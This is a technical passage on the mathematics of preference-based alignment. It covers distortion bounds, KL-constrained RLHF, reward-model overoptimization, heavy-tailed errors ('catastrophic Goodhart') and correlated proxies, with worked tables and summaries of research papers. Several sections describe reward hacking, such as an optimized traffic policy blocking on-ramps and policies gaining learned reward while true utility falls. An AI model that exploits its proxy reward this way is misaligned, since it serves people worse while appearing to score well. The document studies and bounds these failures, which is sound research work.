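Actual populations may be far from these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated annotators who never err, the limit in which every column of the table becomes infinite. A policy trained by Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served of six groups. But this setup left little room for high distortion, because the policies had to stay within 0.5 nats of choosing a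 coffee at random, which itself had a distortion of 1.12.

### How a KL constraint can make the loss exponential

With a KL constraint, the trained policy and the best policy must both stay within the same KL divergence of π_ref. If the benchmark were instead the best policy no further from π_ref than the trained policy is, a method that returned π_ref would have a perfect distortion of 1. The constraint may prevent the policy from always choosing the top response, and then the fitted reward model's ranking of the other responses matters. The argument for the β² bound does not cover those other responses, because it relies on the top response having a Borda score of at least 1/2.

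Take β = 10 and three responses. For 0.02% of people, the utilities of a, b and c are 0, 1 and 0. For everybody else they are 0.1, 0 and 1. Average utility is about 0.1 for a, 0.0002 for b and nearly 1 for c. Let μ put probability 0.00001 on each of a and b and the rest on c. The fit then judges a and b almost entirely by how often they beat c, which is very rarely:

| Response | Wins over c from the 0.02% | Wins over c from everybody else | Win rate against c |
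|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0100% | 0.0123% | 0.0223% |
| b | 0.0200% | 0.0045% | 0.0245% |

The majority's preference for a over b shows up only in how often they mistakenly choose a or b over c. Those mistakes are so rare that the votes of two people in 10,000 outweigh them. The fit therefore ranks b above a, although a has 500 times the average utility and beats b 73% of the time when annotators compare them directly.

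Without a limit on KL divergence, the mistake does no harm, because the policy always answers c. But suppose π_ref splits its probability evenly between a and b and almost never produces c, and the KL divergence is capped at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The policy can then move just enough to put all its probability on a or all of it on b. The best policy chooses a, and the trained policy chooses b. If c is rare enough under π_ref, the distortion is close to 500.

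All but 0.02% of the annotators in this population have identical utilities, so the amount of disagreement is a poor predictor of the worst-case loss of average utility.

In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, the example varies with β. The majority's utility for a is 1/β, and the minority is a fraction 10/(10 + e^β) of the population. The ratio of the two average utilities is then e^β/(10β), which is 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15. They chose these constants to keep the proof simple. At β = 5, the ratio rises to about 15 if the utility for a is smaller and the minority is only just large enough to reverse the ranking. That is more than twice the limit of 6.4 for a policy that can move freely. A uniform μ over a, b and a very large number of near-copies of c has the same effect as building the imbalance into μ directly.

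How rare does c have to be under the reference policy? In the example at β = 10, the fitted rewards are −8.40 for a, −8.32 for b and 0 for c. The step from b to c is more than 100 times the step from a to b, so the trained policy will spend its KL budget on c unless c is extraordinarily expensive. Solving for the best and the trained policies under the cap of log 2 gives:

| π_ref(c) | Average utility, best policy | Average utility, trained policy | Ratio |
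|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−20), about 2 in a billion | 0.11 | 0.088 | 1.3 |
| e^(−100) | 0.10 | 0.037 | 2.7 |
| e^(−300) | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 12 |
| e^(−1000) | 0.10 | 0.00022 | 450 |

So a disaster requires π_ref to give c far less often than twice in a billion draws. Probabilities like e^(−300) are more plausible for text than they look, though. If the compared responses came from another model and are 500 tokens long, π_ref only has to make each token about 1.8 times less likely than that model did for the two log-probabilities to differ by 300 nats. On the other hand, people who like c would presumably like a paraphrase of it, so the relevant probability is the total for all responses as good as c, which may be much larger.

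The assumption of unlimited data is also questionable here. Only about 20 in a million comparisons would be between a and c, and a would very likely lose all of them. It would take roughly 200 billion comparisons for b's lead over a to reach two standard errors. A realistic dataset therefore wouldn't determine how a and b rank. The learned ranking would depend on chance and on how the network generalizes, though it could easily be correct.

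### Pairs that are not drawn independently

The results so far assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the developer can instead pair responses in any pattern, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for every β, even when the policy is unconstrained.

The proof builds a chain of responses in which each one beats the one before it, yet has a lower average utility. There are three equally large groups of annotators, and the first response is worth 1/3 to all of them. To get the next response, take the group that likes the current one best and cut its utility to zero. Then give each of the other two groups slightly less than half of what that group lost. At β = 5 the chain begins like this:

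| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Two groups together gain slightly less than the third loses, so average utility falls. But the two gains, each about half the size of the loss, raise the win rate more than the loss lowers it, because the logistic curve flattens. Gölz and colleagues show that repeating this construction indefinitely drives average utility towards zero.

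Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours in the chain. The fit must match those win rates, so the reward rises at every step and the optimized policy always gives the last response. The distortion grows without limit as the chain gets longer, but slowly. At β = 5, a distortion of 10 needs about 220 responses. Comparing distant responses directly would reveal the problem, since the first response beats the eighth 65% of the time, but the developer rarely does this.

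This pattern of preferences is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show how common similar ones are, but the way the comparisons are chosen is more familiar. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model, deliberately oversamples new and highly ranked models, so the two models in a pair are not drawn independently. A developer who trains in rounds and compares each new model's responses only with its predecessor's would also produce a chain of comparisons.

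### How much of the loss comes from mismatched data

The exponential example requires comparison data very different from the reference policy, with c making up almost all of μ and almost none of π_ref. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what happens when μ = π_ref. In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that this mismatch, rather than RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss.

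The analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. The bounds depend on B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. If neither distribution makes any response more than 10 times as likely as the other, B can be about 2.3, and if the factor is 1,000, B can be about 6.9. The upper and lower bounds match in several regimes of KL regularization strength. In one regime, described as representative, distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors.

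The lower bound is of the same order as the upper bound, so mismatch increases distortion even with clipping, but only in proportion to β and to the logarithm of the density ratio. Raising the density ratio from 10 to 1,000 triples B, and doubling β doubles the bound, again ignoring logarithms. When μ = π_ref, distortion is of order β. No method can do better than about β/2, so ordinary RLHF is then within a constant factor of the best possible.

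The two results don't contradict each other. In their proof, Gölz and colleagues fix β first and then choose π_ref(c) below e^(−2e^β). This makes B larger than 2e^β, or more than 44,000 nats at β = 10, so a bound of order β·B is also exponential in β. The table for π_ref(c) shows that the example produces a large ratio with a smaller mismatch than the proof uses, but B still has to be in the hundreds before the ratio exceeds 10.

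The linearization lemma goes some way towards explaining why matched data help. We saw earlier that training never lowers the policy's win rate against μ below the reference policy's. If μ = π_ref, the reference policy's own win rate is exactly 1/2, so the trained policy wins at least half its comparisons with the reference policy. The lemma then gives

AvgUtil(π) ≥ AvgUtil(π_ref)/ρ.

At β = 10, training can therefore reduce average utility by at most four-fifths from the reference policy's level. In the mismatched example, average utility fell from 0.05 to 0.0002, a factor of 250. Clipping doesn't affect this argument, because it never reverses the order of two rewards.

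We still have to compare the trained policy with the best allowed policy, which may be much better than π_ref. If a method maximizes the average Borda score directly, we can repeat the proof for the freely moving policy. Gölz and colleagues note that IPO, a variant of DPO, does this when there is no penalty. The first step requires the trained policy to have a Borda score of at least 1/2, which it does because π_ref is an allowed policy with that score. The second step is unchanged. Distortion is therefore at most ρ² under any KL cap, or 25 at β = 10, with no exponential term.

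RLHF maximizes the fitted reward instead. This reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score, but the gaps between responses differ, and under a KL constraint the sizes of the gaps determine how the policy uses its KL budget. Gölz and colleagues call this a major technical difficulty in analysing the matched case. Clipping limits the size of the gaps, which is presumably why it makes the analysis easier.

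Clipping rewards can also change the outcome. In the example at β = 10, where c has a reward of 0, if the developer clips rewards at −5, a and b both get −5. The reward model then no longer wrongly ranks b above a, and the policy leaves them equally likely. If the policy cannot produce c, average utility is 0.05 and the best possible is 0.10, so the distortion falls from 500 to 2. Clipping at −9 would change nothing. In another population, clipping at −5 could equally erase a real difference.

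The developer can fix the problem in this example more thoroughly by drawing the compared responses from π_ref. Nearly every comparison of two different responses is then between a and b. Response a wins 73% of these comparisons, and the fit ranks it first.

The exponential lower bound still holds for RLHF without clipping when μ and π_ref may be arbitrarily far apart, but Oko and colleagues reject the conclusion that diverse annotators are enough to produce such a loss. The floor of about β/2 also still holds, as does the lower bound of about β for the Borda winner, which Gölz and colleagues say is the only lower bound they know for the matched case. The rate of β·B applies to a particular regime of regularization, so it does not establish a limit for every penalty weight.

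The non-technical summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the policy in the matched case as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", but the theorem's guarantee, a distortion of order β, is weaker. At β = 10, even a method that achieves the lowest possible distortion may deliver only a fifth of the best average utility. The summary's description of mismatch, that some loss is unavoidable but relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, is closer to what the bound implies.

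The result on correlated pairs also holds, and a mismatch between the dataset and π_ref cannot explain it. In the chain, π_ref can be uniform, and every response except the two at the ends appears in about the same number of comparisons. Individual responses in the dataset therefore have almost the same distribution as π_ref, with density ratios of about 2 at most. Clipping would not help much either. At β = 5, the fitted reward rises by only about 1.5 over the 220 responses that produce a distortion of 10, so any range wide enough for ordinary use would leave the reward unchanged. The matched-data guarantee applies only if the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently and from the right distribution.

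## What happens as the policy moves away from the reference model

Lowering the penalty weight λ moves the policy further from π_ref and raises its average learned reward. Whether people benefit depends on which responses gain probability. As before, the learned reward is r̂ = r* + e, where r* is the reward we want to judge the policy by and e is the error.

### How optimization selects for error

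The policy formula multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/λ), so an overrated response gains as much as one that deserves its score. Differentiating the formula shows what follows. As 1/λ increases, the average of any quantity f over the policy's responses changes at the rate Cov(f, r̂), the covariance of f with the learned reward among the responses the policy currently gives. If f is r̂ itself, this is a variance, so the learned reward never falls. For the true reward the rate is

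Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, e).

The true reward starts to fall when it becomes negatively correlated with the learned reward among the policy's own responses. This is called overoptimization, where further gains in the learned reward come with losses in what people want.

Suppose π_ref gives a plain response half the time, a good one almost half the time, and an overrated one once in 10,000 draws. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, respectively, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

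| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of overrated response | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 0.36 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 7% | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| 1/4 | 3.1 | 37% | 1.73 | −0.12 |
| 1/5 | 7.1 | 81% | 2.63 | −1.44 |

At first, nearly all the gain comes from replacing plain responses with good ones. The overrated response's probability grows by a larger factor at every step, but it starts so low that this hardly matters until λ is below 1/2. The learned reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the overrated response begins to matter.

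Errors do not always cause a downturn in the true reward. Suppose that under π_ref, r* and e are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. At λ = 0.5, training raises the average of each by 2, so half of the apparent gain is real. The policy has moved 4 nats from π_ref, but without the error it could have made the same real gain by moving only 2 nats. The true reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, however far the policy moves. A downturn therefore requires something more than independent normal noise, such as errors that are largest on bad responses.

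### Measured overoptimization curves

The experiments that established the typical curve date from 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimized GPT-3 policies against them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's change from its starting level followed

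d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is e², or about 7.4. Neither factor depends on α or β. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

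Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. KL divergence alone therefore doesn't measure how hard a developer has optimized. A policy with five times as many parameters started with a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would have done, but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

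*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer either of Gao and colleagues' two formulas.

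Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Then no method that uses M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average true reward by more than

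σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with K comes from the KL divergence between a normal distribution and a shifted copy of it. The other term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about any other response. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of 2pM normal draws, which on average is at most about σ·√(2·log(2pM)) above the mean.

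With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ. Real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones, which p represents only crudely.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, this formula explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation and fit the results clearly better than growth in proportion to M or √M. But for the smallest reward model, log M fit about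 as well, because √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other over this range.

### What more comparisons would remove

In all the gold-model experiments, one model supplied every label, so a true reward existed and no annotators disagreed. Aouad and colleagues drew their noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model. They and Gao and colleagues also used noiseless labels, which don't follow the logistic curve but still order the responses correctly. The measured curves therefore mainly reflect limited data, limited network capacity and imperfect training. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the labels and what people want.

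Limited data need not cause a downturn either. Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy chosen using those comparisons, the average learned reward then equals the expected true reward. Optimizing further can therefore never lower the expected true reward, and the curve flattens once the data provide no more information. An ordinary fit lacks this property because it can give a response a high score even when the data contain almost no information about it.

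Misspecification can cause a downturn with unlimited data and an exact fit. In the earlier example with responses D, E and F, the average utilities were 6, 2.8 and 2, but the fit ranked E first. With uniform sampling, the fitted rewards are 1.51 for D, 2.00 for E and 0 for F. Starting from a uniform reference policy, training has this effect:

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
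| No training | 0 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 3.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.06 |
| Near 0 | 1.10 | 2.80 |

Weak optimization helps because the fit correctly ranks F last. Stronger optimization moves probability from D to E and undoes the gain. The curve resembles those of Gao and colleagues, even though every response here is common under π_ref and the developer has unlimited comparisons. A downturn in the measured score is therefore not enough to tell which of the two problems caused it. A developer could find out by collecting more comparisons of the same kind and retraining. If the peak does not move, the cause is probably not a shortage of data.

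### When unanimous comparisons disable the penalty

If A always beats B in the data, the Bradley–Terry model fits an infinite reward gap between them. The policy formula multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/λ), which is then infinite too. The optimal policy therefore never gives B, however large the penalty weight λ is, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

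A real consensus can cause this. Everybody may slightly prefer a clean answer to the same answer with a small typo. If π_ref gives the version with the typo 999 times out of 1,000, moving entirely to the clean version means a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from π_ref, and the optimal policy makes that move at any λ. No finite reward reproduces a unanimous preference, so this is a form of misspecification, and more annotation does not remove it. The policy chooses the better response, but the developer can no longer weigh a small improvement against a large move away from π_ref.

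The more common cause is probably a small sample. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time. The correct reward gap is log 4, and with λ = 1 and equal reference probabilities the policy gives A 80% of the time. But if only five annotators compare the two, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five prefer A, and the policy then gives A every time. Among 10,000 such pairs with five comparisons each, annotators would unanimously prefer the better response in about 3,300 pairs and the worse one in about three.

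With a single comparison per pair, every preference is unanimous, and about 2,000 of the 10,000 favour the worse response. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes single comparisons as common in practice, since datasets often contain two responses and one recorded preference for each prompt. If the model is flexible enough to match every label, it fits an infinite gap to each pair. With repeated comparisons in which A beat B, say, 80 times out of 100, the gap would be finite again and λ would have its usual effect.

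In practice, reward gaps stay finite because developers regularize the reward model or stop training early. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap to the average loss. If annotators unanimously prefer A, the gap is then 2.8, and the policy gives A 94% of the time at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 2. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to the success of ordinary RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Developers can still stop its training early, but its loss keeps falling as the odds of A rise.

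### Heavy-tailed errors

A finite but very large error on rare responses can defeat a KL penalty, just as an infinite gap can. Whether it does depends on how rare the responses are relative to the size of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this through the distribution of the learned reward over the reference policy's responses. This distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that the reward exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

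Their construction starts from π_ref and changes only how often the policy gives responses with an error above some high threshold t. If these responses originally had total probability q, raise it to c/t and scale everything else down slightly. This adds at least about c to the average learned reward, because a fraction c/t of the responses now has an error above t. It costs roughly

(c/t)·log(c/(t·q)) nats.

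Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^(−2). An error above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million draws. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds at least 0.001·10,000 = 10 to the average learned reward, and costs about 0.01 nats. (The actual gain is about 20, because the errors above 10,000 average 20,000.) A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper. With an exponential tail, it does not:

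| Probability of an error above t | Threshold t | Raised to | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−2) | 10,000 | 0.001 | At least 10 | 0.011 |
| t^(−2) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | At least 10 | 0.00015 |
| e^(−t) | 100 | 0.1 | About 10 | 9.7 |
| e^(−t) | 10,000 | 0.001 | About 10 | 10.0 |

For any heavy-tailed learned reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have an average learned reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with vanishing KL divergence has almost the same average utility as π_ref. In the first row of the table, for example, a utility between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.001 on average. The learned reward can thus rise without limit while people gain nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure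 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

The policy formula doesn't apply in this case, because Z, the average of exp(r̂/λ) under π_ref, is infinite for every λ. There is no best policy, because another policy always scores higher. Policies with ever higher scores can have almost no KL divergence or a great deal, and the training process determines which kind the developer gets. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case utility might still rise. The coverage bound sets no limit here either, since an error with a tail of t^(−2) has an infinite mean square.

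Collecting more comparisons would do little to expose such errors, because a developer would need about 100 million draws from π_ref to see one above 10,000.

The KL divergence is only part of the cause. Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does. If the error is independent of utility and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of utility, the average utility of the selected responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. This happens because an extremely high learned reward usually combines an extreme error with an ordinary utility.

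The conclusion reverses when utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility then grows without limit as λ approaches zero. When the tails are light enough for Z to be finite at every λ, this follows from writing exp(r̂/λ) as the product of exp(utility/λ) and exp(error/λ). Because utility and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of utility, so the policy has exactly the utility it would have had without errors. The errors only increase the KL divergence, as in the example with two normal distributions.

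Independence is doing much of the work, and a weaker assumption that sounds sufficient is not. Kwa and colleagues suppose that utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When utility lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The learned reward is therefore unbiased at every level of utility. But the highest learned rewards nearly all belong to responses with a large error, and those have a utility of at most 1. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses with a utility near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, so they come to dominate.)

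To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail that was hard to classify. They then searched for token sequences that maximized Starling's score. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large reward for a small divergence.

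These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not establish it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the experiments could measure only the learned reward, not the error. The paper also notes that if errors were both light-tailed and independent of utility, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found would not occur. It favors the explanation that errors and utility are dependent, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make responses worse.

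A model that can produce only finitely many responses has a bounded reward, which cannot be heavy-tailed. But the example in the table still holds if the reward's upper limit is well above 10,000, so a limit helps only if it is low relative to how rare the highest scores are. Developers can impose a low limit by clipping the reward. However, Kwa and colleagues note that clipping would misspecify the reward when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits, because the agent would ignore very large gains and losses.

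### Stopping early in sequential tasks

To stop before the true reward declines, we need to know when the decline might start. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) answers this question for multi-step tasks. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. The total reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

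In a one-state example, an agent divides its time between activity A, activity B and idleness. The learned rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The agent starts with a third of its time on each, which gives a true reward of 1. The steepest way to increase the learned reward is to move time from idleness to A, which also raises the true reward, to 1.33. Once no idle time remains, the policy has reached a face of the polytope. The learned reward can then rise only if the agent moves time from B to A, which lowers the true reward until it is back to 1 when all the time is on A. The error in the learned reward is the same throughout, but optimizing it lowers the true reward only after the idle time runs out.

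Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors after removing any part that affects all policies equally. At each stage, the developer computes how much the learned reward rises per unit of distance moved, as a fraction of the fastest possible rise, and stops when this fraction drops below sin θ. In the example, the fraction is 1 on the way to the face and 0.5 along it. The actual angle is 60°, and sin 60° is about 0.87, so a developer who knows the angle stops at the peak. If the angle were known to be less than 30°, the agent could safely continue, because no reward that close to the learned one decreases along the face.

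The rule guarantees that training stops before any reward within θ of the learned one can fall. If the rate of improvement declines steadily during training, as it does under steepest ascent, the policy at the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy reached during training. The guarantee fails if θ is too small. A value for θ might come from a learning algorithm's error rate or from experts evaluating some behaviour directly, but comparisons alone cannot provide one when the choice model may be wrong.

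Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments, with random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs without the rule. It never fell when the rule was used, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Stopping early loses reward because most rewards within θ would have kept rising. In the example, if the learned reward had been exactly right, the developer would have stopped at 1.67 when 2 was available.

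### Rewards that are right only near the reference policy

The angle between two rewards weights every response equally, however rare. In the opening example with the overrated response, the angle is 142°, so the true and learned rewards point in nearly opposite directions. But their correlation under π_ref is 0.995, because π_ref almost never produces the response on which they differ.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that developers normally have a correlation of this kind. They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under a reference policy. They call the proxy hackable if fully optimizing it can give a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. The misspecified fit for D, E and F meets both definitions. Its correlation with average utility under the uniform reference policy is 0.46, and fully optimizing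 it lowers average utility from 3.6 to 2.8.

Their main theorem limits the damage for any policy π that gives only responses π_ref can also give. Measure each reward's gain over π_ref in units of its standard deviation under π_ref. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(learned gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where χ² is the mean squared density ratio C(π) minus 1. The proof splits the standardized learned reward into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much a policy can gain from the remainder, as in the coverage bound. Here, though, the developer needs to know only a correlation, and the result is a guarantee relative to π_ref, not to the best available policy.

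In the example with the overrated response, the bound is almost exact. At λ = 1/2, χ² is 1.5, and the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.34. It rises by 0.35. At λ = 1/4, χ² is about 1,360, and the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.62. It falls by that amount.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was minus the total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The two were positively correlated under ordinary driving, but the optimized policy blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. For language models, they followed Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while optimizing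 it with the best KL penalty they tried raised the true reward to 16.8. In all five environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimizing it without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved.

In tasks with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalizing each action's distance from the reference policy is not enough for a guarantee like theirs. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at every step together pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The χ² in the theorem therefore compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there. For a language model giving a single response, this is the same as comparing how often the two policies give each response.

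*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. Both approaches depend on r, which a developer can estimate only by obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's responses. In the example with the overrated response, about 90% of samples of 1,000 responses would not include it. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and the theorem would appear to require no penalty.

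## How large the departures are in real preference data

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and several datasets show how often. There is much less evidence about cycles, and nearly all the measured rates come from AI judges. There is no good estimate of the decisiveness β, on which the worst-case results depend most.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between an annotator's two scores counts as their preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, meaning that they preferred different answers and at least one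 preference was more than slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was the length or detail of the answers, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste or from unclear prompts rather than careless annotation, but they agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

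Annotators can disagree without contradicting Bradley–Terry, which represents a 70% win rate as a reward gap of 0.85. Differences in taste become a problem when they produce win rates that no set of rewards can fit exactly, as in the population that was half decided and half indifferent. Counting the pairs that annotators disagree on doesn't measure how far the win rates depart from the model.

Developers often clean the data by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, which exaggerates the majority's preference. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators prefers A 78% of the time, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.29. When preferences are nearly even, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.5. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on majority labels from MultiPref, it gave its favoured answer an average win probability of 66% on pairs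 that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered this to 58%. Under either method, the model was about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

### A test on 1.8 million votes

Votes from Chatbot Arena allow a direct check of Bradley–Terry's rule for multiplying odds. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, gave each model i a score s_i and assumed that

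log-odds that i beats j = k·(s_i − s_j),

where k is 1 for unrelated models and may differ from 1 for related ones. Votes alone cannot determine a separate k for every pair, so they sorted the pairs by family relationship before looking at any votes. In the data from 2023 and 2024, k was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Bradley–Terry would make all three equal to 1. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

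For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that were not ties (standard error about half a percentage point), while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller release from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The figure for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21 if the analysis includes all ties.

One explanation is that similar models give answers with mostly the same strengths and weaknesses, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Mixed tastes among voters could produce the same pattern, and the Arena data aren't enough to separate the two explanations. In either case, a positive k changes the size of a preference but never its direction, so this departure creates no cycles. Correcting for it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

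Squared deviations from the fitted win rates were 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. With about 430 votes per pair, a typical remaining misfit of roughly 2 percentage points would account for the excess, although repeat voters and changes over time may explain part of it. Near a 50% win rate, 2 points correspond to a divergence κ of about 0.0008 nats. If answers to a single prompt had the same misfit, the earlier regret bound, with C = 4 for both policies, would be about 0.6 when rewards differ by at most 1, and would exceed the largest possible regret when they differ by up to 4. These figures are optimistic, because κ in the bound is measured from the reward we care about, which may fit the votes worse than the best-fitting scores do.

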